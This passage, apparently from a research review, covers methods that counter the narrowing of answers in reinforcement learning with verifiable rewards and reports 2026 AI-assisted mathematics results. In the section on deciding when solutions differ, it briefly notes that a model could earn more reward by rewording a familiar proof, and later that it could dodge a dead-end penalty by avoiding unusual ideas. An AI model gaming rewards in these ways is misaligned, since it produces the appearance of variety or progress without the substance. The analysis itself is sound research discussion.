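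This success need not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that a forward KL penalty does not by itself prevent collapse, because they analysed a penalty that competes with a reward on the same problem. DPH-RL uses no reward on near-perfect problems, so there it only minimises the forward KL divergence from a fixed target, the starting model, which is already right most of the time. However, DPH-RL can only preserve the starting model's proportions, whereas MARA is designed to make them more even.

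The method also stops reinforcing problems the model has mastered, but rehearsal seems to account for most of the gain in pass@16 on BIRD. In an ablation with η at 0.01, where the rehearsal term has little effect, pass@16 was 68.1%, about the same as GRPO's. With η at 0.2, it was 72.4%.

Applying both losses to every problem raised pass@16 on BIRD to 76.6%, slightly above the starting model, but cut accuracy on one attempt to 57.4%, below GRPO's. Similarly, *SAGE* (2026) reports that earlier methods for weakening or replacing the KL penalty often raised pass@k but made training unstable or lowered accuracy.

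### Giving rare answers more credit

GRPO reinforces a common solution more often because the solution fills more of each group. Sinha and colleagues cancel this effect by dividing each reward by the share of the group that reached the same outcome. In their method, IPS-GRPO (IPS stands for inverse probability scaling), a rollout with outcome o gets

$$\tilde{r}(o) = \frac{r(o)}{\max(\hat{p}(o), \epsilon)}$$

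where p̂ is the outcome's share of the group and ε limits how large the reward can become.

Suppose eight rollouts contain five copies of a correct answer A, one copy of another correct answer B, and two wrong answers. If ε doesn't limit the rewards, each copy of A gets a reward of 1/(5/8), or 1.6, B gets 1/(1/8), or 8, and the wrong answers get 0. The mean reward is (5 × 1.6 + 8)/8, or 2. B's reward is 6 above the mean, but A's is 0.4 below it, so the update makes A less likely even though it is correct.

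When ε has no effect, the mean equals the number of different correct answers in the group. With two correct answers, the rule pushes down one that fills more than half the group, and with three, one that fills more than a third. If A were the only correct answer, the mean would be 1 and A would be pushed up as usual. Unlike GRPO, this rule also produces an update when all eight rollouts are correct, as long as they include more than one answer, so it can keep restoring balance between answers after the model has mastered a problem.

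Sinha and colleagues tested IPS-GRPO on HypoSpace, a benchmark of puzzles that each have a known, finite set of valid answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured the share of valid answers it found through repeated sampling.

| Task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit the results of interventions | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures that match a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
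| Logical expressions that fit a set of observations | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These are the largest gains in variety reported for any method here, but the test did not measure how often a single answer was valid. The results also depended heavily on the settings. On the causal task with ε at 0.2, the model recovered 43.9% of the valid answers with groups of 16, 25.6% with groups of 32 and 42.2% with groups of 64. Sinha and colleagues attribute such swings to a trade-off in which larger groups estimate the shares better but can give rare answers extreme rewards.

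If IPS-GRPO treats the final answer as the outcome, it would change nothing on a mathematics problem with a single correct answer. It would multiply the rewards of all correct rollouts by the same number, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel that number. To preserve different methods, someone would first have to label the method used in each rollout.

### Using the model's own probabilities

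Lochab and colleagues avoid labels by using the probability that the policy gives to each text. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), adds a penalty for an uneven split to the usual objective:

$$L = \log Z - \tau\, \text{KL}(u \,\|\, q)$$

Here Z is the probability of being correct, q is how the policy divides its correct answers, u is an even division, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the method redistributes credit among the n correct rollouts in a group. Each one's usual advantage is multiplied by n times the weight

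$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\, \frac{1/\hat{q}_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat{q}_j}$$

where q̂ is the rollout's probability divided by the total for the correct rollouts. The weights add up to 1, so the correct rollouts get the same total credit as before, with more of it going to unlikely ones.

The test used about 10,000 mathematics problems for training and five competition sets for evaluation. The table gives the average scores.

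| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO left accuracy about the same in the two larger models and lowered it by two points in the smallest. Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of equations in a correct solution that did not appear in the other correct solutions to the same problem. UCPO raised the average share from 0.182 to 0.215, so the solutions differed in more than their wording. An ordinary entropy bonus reduced it to 0.154, probably because it can spread probability over wrong answers and different phrasings. UCPO takes about as long to train as GRPO.

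The formula could divide credit very unevenly when texts are long. If one correct rollout is 10 nats less likely than the others, its inverse probability is about 22,000 times as large, so it gets nearly all of the credit that τ sets aside. A method that uses only the order of the probabilities avoids this problem.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, rank the rollouts in each group from most likely (rank 0) to least likely. Their *unlikeliness reward* for a correct rollout is

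$$r_i = 1 - \beta_{\text{rank}}\, \frac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G}$$

where G is the group size. With β_rank at 0.25, the most likely rollout in a group of eight gets 0.75 if it is correct, and the least likely gets 0.97. Wrong rollouts still get 0, and the method skips groups that are all correct or all wrong.

The next table shows the advantages that all three rules give the eight rollouts from earlier, before division by the standard deviation. The UCPO values use a τ of 0.3 and treat each copy of A as five times as likely as B. The unlikeliness reward values are calculated as if the copies of A differ slightly in wording and rank first to fifth, followed by B and then the wrong answers.

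| Rule | Each copy of A | B | Each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Inverse probability scaling | −0.40 | 6.00 | −2.00 |
| UCPO | 0.22 | 0.40 | −0.75 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 0.13 to 0.25 | 0.29 | −0.62 |

Only inverse scaling gives B more total credit than the five copies of A. The other two rules narrow the gap in credit, which slows the feedback loop but may not stop it.

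He and colleagues designed their reward after looking for the feedback loop in a real model. They used GRPO to train the fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 7-billion-parameter Lean prover, and checked whether each correct proof sampled during training had become more likely by the end. Proofs that were already likely usually had, but the least likely proofs in a group almost never had. This is better evidence for the loop than a simulation with one logit per answer, because the prover shares its weights across thousands of theorems. However, the researchers sorted the proofs by likelihood, not by method.

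The model made 32 attempts at each of the 9,600 training theorems, in a single pass through the set. It solved 7,707 of them without any training, 7,860 while training with GRPO, and 8,023 while training with the unlikeliness reward. On new theorems, the unlikeliness reward improved pass@k at large k but slightly lowered it at one and two attempts. Training with this reward also used a KL penalty five times as high, but a run with only the higher penalty did little better than the untrained model at large k.

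Taking two gradient steps per batch instead of one raised the total from 8,023 to 8,065. The first step can push likely proofs to GRPO's clipping limit, so the second acts more on the less likely ones. The extra gradient step adds about 70 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes 190. In a larger run with both changes, the prover solved 50.6% of miniF2F in 128 attempts, compared with 49.2% for the starting model and 51.2% for DeepSeek's own RL version. Most of the advantage seen on the team's own theorems disappeared on this standard benchmark.

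### Rewarding a set of attempts

Training can optimise pass@k directly, which suits people who plan to sample many times and keep the best result. *Max@k*, the expected best score among k attempts, generalises pass@k to rewards other than 0 and 1.

In *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) present MaxPO, a method that defines a rollout's advantage as the difference between two averages. The first is the average best score across all sets of k rollouts in the group that include this rollout. The second is the same average across the sets that leave it out. They show that several earlier methods use the same signal up to a scaling factor.

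With eight rollouts, rewards of 0 or 1 and k = 2, a correct rollout gets these advantages. The plain advantage here is the rollout's reward minus the average reward of the other seven.

| Correct rollouts out of eight | Plain advantage | Max@2 advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0 |

If seven of the eight rollouts are correct, any two include a correct one, so one more success adds nothing. Max@k training therefore concentrates on problems the model usually fails, and stops reinforcing answers to problems it has nearly mastered. This can slow narrowing, but all correct rollouts in a group still get the same advantage, whether they use a second method or repeat the first.

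Takashiro and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B with k = 2 and tested them on five mathematics sets. GRPO was competitive when the models had very few attempts, but MaxPO did better with moderate and large numbers of attempts. MaxPO raised pass@256 by 2.4% for Llama and 5.2% for Qwen compared with PKPO, an earlier method whose advantages are never negative. MaxPO's extra calculations use only the rewards, so they add little computation to that needed for generating rollouts.

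Lochab and colleagues also tested a pass@k method, which had the largest drop in accuracy of all the methods they compared. Its average pass@1 was 5 to 7 points lower than GRPO's, while pass@64 was 0.2 to 3.1 points higher, so it is a poor choice for anyone who will read only the first answer.

### A learned judge of difference

In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to decide whether two responses mean the same thing, using examples labelled by people. Their method, DARLING, multiplies each rollout's reward by the share of the other rollouts that differ from it:

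$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \frac{\text{number of other rollouts that differ from } y_i}{n - 1}$$

In the group with five copies of A, each copy differs from three of the other seven rollouts, so its reward is 3/7, or 0.43. B differs from all seven, so its reward is 1. The group's mean reward is 0.39, which gives each copy of A an advantage of 0.04 and B an advantage of 0.61. Because the two terms are multiplied, a wrong answer gets no reward for being unusual, as it could if they were added.

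Li, Zhang and colleagues first trained chat models, using a learned reward model instead of a verifier. In one benchmark, GPT-4o compared the chat models' responses with those of a reference model. A second benchmark counted the distinct responses to each prompt.

| Model | Win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 31.9% | 5.28 |
| After GRPO | 48.7% | 2.08 |
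| After GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 45.6% | 3.53 |
| After DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, before training | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| After GRPO | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| After GRPO with the unlikeliness reward | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| After DARLING | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING improved both quality and variety at both sizes, and the larger model's responses became more varied than before training. The benchmark that counts distinct responses comes from the same research that supplied the classifier's training data, which may favour DARLING, but this does not affect the win rates. Li, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 14 billion parameters on 10,000 mathematics problems, using a verifier's verdict as the reward. They report that DARLING achieved higher pass@1 and pass@k than GRPO.

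DARLING needs more compute than methods that only rearrange rewards, because its classifier compares every pair of responses to a prompt. That takes 28 comparisons for a group of eight responses and would take 2,016 for a group of 64.

### Keeping solutions the model has stopped producing

Reweighting cannot help a solution that is too rare to appear in the group, so *replay* methods store earlier successes and train on them again. Re:Max, for example, keeps one example of each solution mode, so common modes take up no more of the memory than rare ones.

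Replay helped in most of d'Aliberti and colleagues' tests of withdrawn options, but a memory can hold only solutions that the model has already produced. Replay is therefore better at preventing losses than at finding new solutions. Keeping one example per mode also requires a verifier that can identify modes. DPH-RL's stored answers are a simpler memory that doesn't need such a verifier, but they include only one answer per problem, so they can't directly preserve several solutions to the same problem. They probably help by preserving general habits that carry over between problems.

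### Training less on easy problems

If repeated practice on mastered problems causes narrowing, giving those problems less weight should reduce it. *Focal scaling*, which Lochab and colleagues tested, shrinks the advantages on prompts with high success rates. Compared with GRPO, it raised average pass@64 by 1.5 to 3.2 points across their three models but lowered pass@1 by 0.7 to 2.7 points. UCPO did better than focal scaling on both measures in all three models, so changing how credit is divided within a group worked better in this test than changing how much each problem counts.

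Yuan and colleagues' results conflict with Todd Zhou's on whether to train on problems with no correct rollouts, which suggests that a rule for choosing problems that works with one algorithm may not work with another. In the DPH-RL ablation, withdrawing rewards from mastered problems did little to improve pass@16 without rehearsal.

### Changing how people sample

Raising the temperature is the easiest change because it requires no training. But it acts on every token, and only a few tokens decide which method a solution uses. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of choosing a rare method at one token, then writes 200 more tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of an error that makes the solution wrong. If each choice is between two tokens, raising the temperature has the following effects.

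| Temperature | Chooses the rare method | Avoids every slip | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 82% | 2.5% |
| 1.2 | 5.2% | 53% | 2.8% |
| 2 | 15% | 0.2% | 0.03% |

A small increase in temperature makes the rare method slightly more likely but greatly reduces accuracy, while a large increase makes nearly every solution wrong. Real models can correct some slips, so they would usually lose less accuracy. Li, Zhang and colleagues compared GRPO and DARLING at five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. DARLING had the better combination of quality and variety at both model sizes, so adjusting the temperature did not make up for the variety GRPO had removed.

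Varying only the start of a solution is more precise. Burton did this with a list of openings, without retraining the prover, but someone has to write a suitable list for each kind of problem.

Another option is to divide the attempts between models that have converged on different answers. If one model always gives A and another always gives B, neither has any variety alone, but if each gives four answers, 16 of the 28 possible pairs differ. Pairing the hosted models in ModeBench had a similar benefit. However, accuracy becomes an average of the two models' accuracies, which is why it fell so far when Zhou and Li divided attempts between an early and a late checkpoint. Using two equally capable models avoids most of that loss. Training the same model twice may not produce different answers, because both runs can converge on whichever answer the base model already gave most often.

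### Which methods improve both accuracy and variety

This table compares the main training methods with GRPO. In several of the tests, pass@k is the closest available measure of variety, but it also rises when a model becomes more accurate on hard problems.

| Method | Accuracy on one attempt | Variety or pass@k | Largest model | Programming or formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MARA | about equal | higher on a two-answer task | 3B | no |
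| DPH-RL | higher | higher | 32B | SQL |
| IPS-GRPO | not measured | much higher | 4B | no |
| UCPO | equal or 2 points lower | higher | 7B | no |
| Unlikeliness reward | slightly lower | higher | 7B (70B for chat) | Lean |
| MaxPO | about equal | higher at large k | 7B | no |
| DARLING | higher | higher | 14B (70B for chat) | no |

The evidence for improving accuracy and variety together is strongest for DPH-RL and DARLING. Variety can improve accuracy because more varied rollouts include more successes to learn from, which is how Li, Zhang and colleagues explain DARLING's better quality. The advantage may depend on the starting model. DPH-RL began with models that already solved many of the training problems most of the time, so there were good answers to rehearse.

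Only DPH-RL was tested on writing code, and that code was SQL queries, which are short. None of the seven methods was tested on large programs, where a choice of design could matter most. Only DPH-RL and DARLING were tested on mathematics or code with models above 8 billion parameters. Few of the studies compare these methods under the same conditions, so the sizes of their gains can't be compared directly.

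### Deciding when two solutions differ

Every method that rewards variety needs a rule for what counts as a different solution, even if nobody states it. The rule is easy to define in HypoSpace because a program can list all the valid answers and compare them exactly, but mathematical proofs and ordinary programs have no such list.

MARA, UCPO and the unlikeliness reward treat each text as a separate solution, so a model could get a higher reward by wording its usual proof in an unusual way. The rise in UCPO's equation measure suggests that the model trained with UCPO changed more than its wording, but solutions with different equations can still follow the same idea.

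DARLING's classifier can ignore differences in wording, but it was trained on people's comparisons of chat responses. In one of the paper's examples, a 70-billion-parameter model was asked where to shop for a leather wallet. Before training with DARLING, it named Amazon four times. Afterwards, it named Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and then Bellroy again, with a different reason. Li, Zhang and colleagues call the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct, but someone who wanted four different shops would have only three. It is similarly unclear whether two proofs that reach the same lemma by different routes should count as distinct, and a classifier trained on chat has little basis for deciding.

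Running two programs only partly shows whether they take different approaches. Two sorting programs return the same list on every input even if one compares neighbouring items and the other repeatedly splits the list in half, so a rule based on outputs would count them as the same. Running time on large inputs would distinguish these two, but not two equally fast algorithms built on different ideas. The right rule depends on why someone wants variety. A person looking for a faster program needs different algorithms, while a person who expects one software library to fail needs programs that use different libraries.

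## New results in mathematics and programming from models trained this way

In 2026, models from companies that use reinforcement learning produced hundreds of results that were new to mathematicians, although narrowing could make such results harder to find. One correct proof is enough to settle an open conjecture, but problems often stay open because the usual approaches fail, and a model that has converged on a few of those approaches seems unlikely to find another.

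### Why narrowing might prevent discovery

Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his founding work on reinforcement learning, argues in his 2026 speech *AI Creativity and Discovery* that a generative model's output can be novel or good, but never both at once. The output is good when the model follows its training data, because people wrote good examples, but any departure from that data is random. He says discovery requires trying many things, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. In his account, a model trained only to imitate can't evaluate what it produces, so a good new idea "flickers into existence" and disappears.

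A random combination of two known techniques can be both new and correct, so "never both" is too strong. Sutton himself describes an idea that appears and is lost, which implies that this happens, but the imitating model has no way to recognise the idea.

Sutton exempts reinforcement learning from the criticism, and he names AlphaProof and Claude Code among the systems that have found things both new and good. RLVR has all three of his steps, since the rollouts vary, the verifier evaluates them and the update retains what worked. But when the model narrows, retaining what worked reduces the variation in later rollouts. Sutton describes a similar problem in neural networks. Their small random starting weights supply variety only once, and the network tends to lose its ability to learn as training continues. To counter this, his group periodically resets little-used neurons to random values.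 In RLVR, most of the variety comes from pretraining, and plain GRPO has no step that widens the distribution again. Sutton does not make this argument against RLVR, but it follows naturally from his theory.

In *Thinking Inside the Box*, Hollis Robbins (2026), a former dean at two public institutions, criticises reinforcement learning directly. She writes that developers set the benchmarks in advance and then reward "conformity to the criteria", and compares this with course design that starts from approved learning outcomes and throws out interesting tangents. She cites several studies of narrowing, and an experiment in which training a model by reinforcement learning to generate research ideas improved the average idea but led to fewer great ones. She also finds that the newest models steer her back towards consensus, with replies that she is overstating her case or needs evidence, when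 her evidence is unpublished observations from her time as a dean.

Her argument treats rubrics and proof checkers alike. A rubric can list what a good answer should contain, which favours familiar answers. A proof checker requires only that each step follows from the ones before, so a valid proof passes even if nobody has used its method before. Her own experience also concerns claims that no program can check, and a model's request for evidence could come from other parts of its training. Her argument is stronger on the choice of questions. RLVR needs problems that someone has already posed and a program can mark, so it gives a model little practice in deciding what is worth asking.

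A colleague of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström argued that AI cannot be creative because it has never posed a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) replies that no AI could have met this standard yet, because mathematicians take years to decide which open problems are important and the best models have been capable of independent research-level work for less than a year. He is right that it is too early to apply this standard, but his reply does not establish how good the models' questions are.

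### What was new in three results

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fell into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. An average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the proofs had Lean versions.

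If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. That figure depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose, so it is weak evidence about open problems in general. But it shows that the results did not require a separate, large effort for each problem.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from 26 October, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which dates from 1991. A gentle wave can later focus into a sharp peak, as ripples moving inward from the edge of a round pool do at its centre, and at that instant it can be much rougher than it was at the start. But it cannot stay focused for long, so its average roughness over time should be lower than its roughness at the worst instant, by an amount the conjecture gives.

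The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. This conjecture says that a set containing a line segment of length one in every direction must have the full dimension of the space around it, even though it can have zero volume. The two conjectures are related because a wave is a sum of pieces that each travel along a thin tube. If tubes pointing in many directions fitted into too small a region, the pieces could stay concentrated for longer than local smoothing allows. Mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case of Kakeya only in 2025. The new part is the proof, since mathematicians had already posed both conjectures and knew that local smoothing implies Kakeya.

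The same announcement reports that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that a standard problem about satisfying logical clauses takes exponential time in the worst case. It was a common working assumption, which computer scientists used to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm. The conclusion that it is false was itself new.

The third result is a faster algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted it in November 2026. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that they credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as checking, simplifying and clarifying. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of links.

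Researchers had come very close to this before. Karger, Klein and Tarjan published a linear-time algorithm in 1995 that relied on random choices, and Chazelle published one in 2000 that used none but was very slightly slower than linear. In 2002, Pettie and Ramachandran published an algorithm that they proved to be as fast as any that works by comparing costs, up to a constant factor, but they didn't know how fast that was. If the new algorithm also works only by comparing costs, then Pettie and Ramachandran's has always run in linear time. The new result therefore mainly adds to what people know about the problem, and it may not make software that uses spanning trees noticeably faster.

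### What OpenAI has said about the training

OpenAI says in its system card for the 2025 models o3 and o4-mini that it trains its reasoning models "to reason through reinforcement learning". These models can write a long internal chain of thought before they answer. The October results came from a newer model. When OpenAI announced them, it called the model an "internal frontier model" and did not explain how the model had been trained.

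OpenAI very likely still used reinforcement learning, but outsiders do not know how much of the training used verifiers or whether OpenAI took steps to preserve variety. DeepSeek has been more open about its training. Robbins explains that it trained R1-Zero with verifiers for mathematics and code and a separate reward for the right format, but OpenAI's method may differ.

### Many ideas in one attempt

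Measures such as PCMD compare the final answers of separate attempts. In a long attempt, a model can try several ideas and report only the one that worked, so the answers can look alike even when the model searched broadly.

Suppose a model knows 20 techniques, and each has a 5% chance of working on a given problem, independently of the others. One version of the model picks a single technique at random in each attempt. Another goes through all 20 in the same order every time and stops at the first that works. They would solve these shares of a large set of problems:

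| Version | One attempt per problem | 20 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One technique at random | 5% | 48% |
| All 20 in a fixed order | 64% | 64% |

The second version always gives the same solution to a problem, so its PCMD is zero. Yet one of its long attempts solves more problems than 20 short attempts by the first version, some of which repeat techniques it has already tried. The drawback of the second version's repetition is that further attempts solve no additional problems. Neither version can solve a problem that needs a twenty-first technique.

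The example assumes that the model detects when a technique has failed. RLVR can encourage this, because a rollout that reaches the answer after nineteen failed attempts gets the same reward as one that reaches it directly. The update then reinforces the failed attempts and the decisions to abandon them, along with the final solution.

A company can also spread its attempts over many problems. Even if a model usually takes the same approach to a given problem, it still tries thousands of approaches across 4,000 problems. Narrowing mostly reduces the benefit of a second attempt at the same problem, and most of the October results came from a single prompt.

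The approach a model uses most often may also be one that people have not tried. A specialist in one field may never have come across a technique that is routine in another, but a model trained on text from both fields may try it first.

People can supply variety too. GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave nearly the same colouring every time on ModeBench, also helped with research on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge worked on the problem for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's Codex, mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, and had a breakthrough in August 2026. Because they could keep giving the models new directions, their success is weaker evidence of how widely a model searches on its own.

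OpenAI's own work on these equations needed less human direction. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity in finite time, meaning that the smooth solution breaks down. OpenAI had set agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others at the same time. According to the passage Willison quotes, the agents reached the result about 88 hours after the first of them started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check a Lean version of the proof.

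Lean therefore confirmed this proof after the agents had found it. During the search, the agents had to judge for themselves which arguments to pursue. A verifier makes it safe to attempt a thousand problems and keep the few successes, but it can't identify a promising half-finished argument unless someone has turned its parts into statements the verifier can check.

### A search that keeps different programs

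Some systems put the variety outside the model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), improves computer programs by an evolutionary search. The user provides a starting program and a second program that scores any attempt. The system then repeats a loop:

1. It picks an earlier program from a database, together with a few others as inspiration.
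2. It puts them in a prompt and asks a Gemini model for changes.
3. It runs the changed program and scores it.
4. It stores promising results in the database for later rounds.

AlphaEvolve's database uses two older ideas to avoid filling up with near-copies of one program, which would soon happen if it kept only the highest scorers. One is to sort programs by their features and keep the best of each kind, so that an unusual program survives even if it scores lower than the top program. The other is to divide the programs into separate populations, or "islands", that evolve mostly on their own and occasionally exchange members.

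The model's weights do not change during the search, so the system cannot undo any narrowing from training. It works around the narrowing by changing the prompt. A model that would always edit the same program in the same way has to do something else when given a different program. This has a similar effect to Burton's list of openings, except that the search produces the new starting points, so nobody has to write them.

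AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method based on Strassen's 1969 algorithm. On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result in about three-quarters of cases and improved on it in about a fifth. When Novikov and colleagues removed the evolution and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results were worse. However, the method depends on a score that rises gradually. The search can build on a program that is slightly faster than the last one, but a proof with one wrong step may get no credit.

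Google DeepMind's AlphaProof gets variety by varying the problems it trains on. For a hard theorem, it generates many variants of the statement, trains on them by reinforcement learning with Lean checking the proofs, and then returns to the original. Some variants are easier, so they provide a training signal even when every attempt at the original fails.

### Known techniques and new examples

In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026), the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers looks for a pattern in the problems that models had solved by early August. He was writing just after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He noticed that nearly all of the most famous results were examples or counterexamples rather than proofs of general statements.

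One of the ten concerns colouring all the links between n points with k colours so that no triangle has three sides of one colour. Repeatedly dividing the points in half, with a new colour for the links between halves each time, works for up to 2^k points, or 1,024 with ten colours. Repeatedly dividing them into five parts, with two new colours each time, works for up to 5^(k/2) points, or 3,125 with ten colours. One colour links the five parts in a pentagon and the other links them in a five-pointed star, and neither contains a triangle. Both numbers grow exponentially with k, but OpenAI's result shows that the maximum number of points grows faster than any exponential. Gowers had worked on the problem long ago and had looked in the same direction.

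He doubts that models have a special talent for counterexamples. He thinks they do well on problems where the best method is to try many ideas, "not necessarily particularly novel", until one works, because they know a lot of mathematics and work very fast. Experts often tell him that a solution amazed them at first, but that the approach turned out not to be very new and the right person could have found it with a small hint.

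Random constructions and stocks of standard examples suit this style. Other methods need more judgement, such as leaving the desired object unspecified, starting to prove that it has the required property, and learning from the proof what the object must be like. Doing this well requires sensing when the work is getting closer to a solution, and Gowers thinks models have less of this "nose" than people do. He found that GPT-5.6 Pro often produced approaches that looked promising until he thought about them carefully. Its output also included claimed reductions of his question to a narrower one, sometimes five in a row without obvious progress.

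Gowers describes models that try a great many ideas but choose poorly among them. This weakness is different from narrowing, but a model can have both, because it can try a long list of known ideas in every attempt and still try much the same list each time.

Other writers describe the ideas similarly. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, wrote in May that the systems were still mostly reusing techniques from the literature. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) divides the results into counterexamples and new applications of existing techniques that experts did not know or had not thought of using. The main counterexample it discusses is to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about when a map given by polynomials can be reversed by polynomials. This counterexample was quick to check but hard to find among a vast number of candidates.

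Applying a known technique where nobody had thought to use it still counts as new, and much human mathematics does this. Gowers's pattern has also weakened since August, because local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis, whose proof came in November, are both general theorems. Gowers expected rapid change and proposed a test for a further step, a proof that surprises him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem did. That solution used a method unlike anything he had considered, and other mathematicians soon found more uses for it. It will take time to apply this test to the October manuscripts, which OpenAI describes as "a form of raw research data".

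Gowers also suggests changing the reward so that a model loses points for exploring too many dead ends or for taking the answer from the literature. The penalty for dead ends might teach the model to drop bad ideas sooner. It might also increase narrowing, because unusual ideas are more likely than familiar ones to be dead ends, and a model could avoid the penalty by not trying unusual ideas.

Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32, as Quanta Magazine reported in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. A curve's *rank* is the number of independent rational points needed to generate all the others, apart from a finite set. The curves are new, but the searches used a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The main question, whether ranks have an upper limit, remains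 open. Answering it requires an argument that covers infinitely many curves, which no list of record curves can provide.

### Research that no program can mark

Most research produces results that are harder to check than a proof. Epoch AI, a research group, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

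A model might rely on its first attempt because narrowing has left it few alternatives, or because it rates that attempt as good enough. Its preference for its own work supports the second explanation. In Sutton's terms, the evaluation step fails, and extra variety would not help much, because a model that cannot pick the better of two drafts gains little from writing both.

The difference from mathematics therefore lies partly in how the work is judged. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so a company can generate proofs in bulk and trust the ones that pass. Epoch's staff had to grade the work by hand. Robbins's complaint about consensus fits better here than in formal mathematics, because a model that judges its own drafts may favour those that resemble what it already tends to write.

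### What outsiders cannot measure

None of the 2026 results shows whether RLVR helped or hindered the search for new ideas, because that would require a comparison with the base versions of the models, which are not public. A trained model may have solved a problem that its base model could never have solved in practice. But a less narrow model that was equally able to carry a long argument through might have solved several hundred more of the 4,000.

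Even with the base model, the comparison would be difficult. A model fresh from pretraining is unlikely to sustain hours of organised reasoning, so it would probably fail for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Checkpoints from several stages of the reinforcement learning run would be more useful. Researchers could give each one the same open problems and the same amount of computing, then see whether later checkpoints fail on any problems that earlier ones solved.

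The failed attempts would also be informative. If the model tried the 3,600 or so unsolved problems again and solved hardly any, the reason could be narrowing or the difficulty of the problems. To find out which, someone would have to read the attempts and see whether the model kept trying the same ideas. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, which is far too few for this, and results that it chose to publish don't show how the failed attempts went.

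Outside access is in dispute. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians, which OpenAI had helped assemble, asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI followed the group's advice on how to publish but continued the tests, saying they help it develop better tools for mathematics.

It can also be hard to tell where an idea came from. Gowers points out that when a model produces what looks like the result of deep thought, it may have found a similar argument in the literature. In the case of the Navier–Stokes proof, Buckmaster says that OpenAI first prompted its model on the problem after information about his and Alpöge's work had reached the company. The two had put their drafts into Codex, and he asked whether the model had been trained on those sessions. By his account, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but the company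 did not answer the question about training. If the model had learned from those drafts, the proof would be just as valid, but it would be much weaker evidence that the model can find new ideas by itself.
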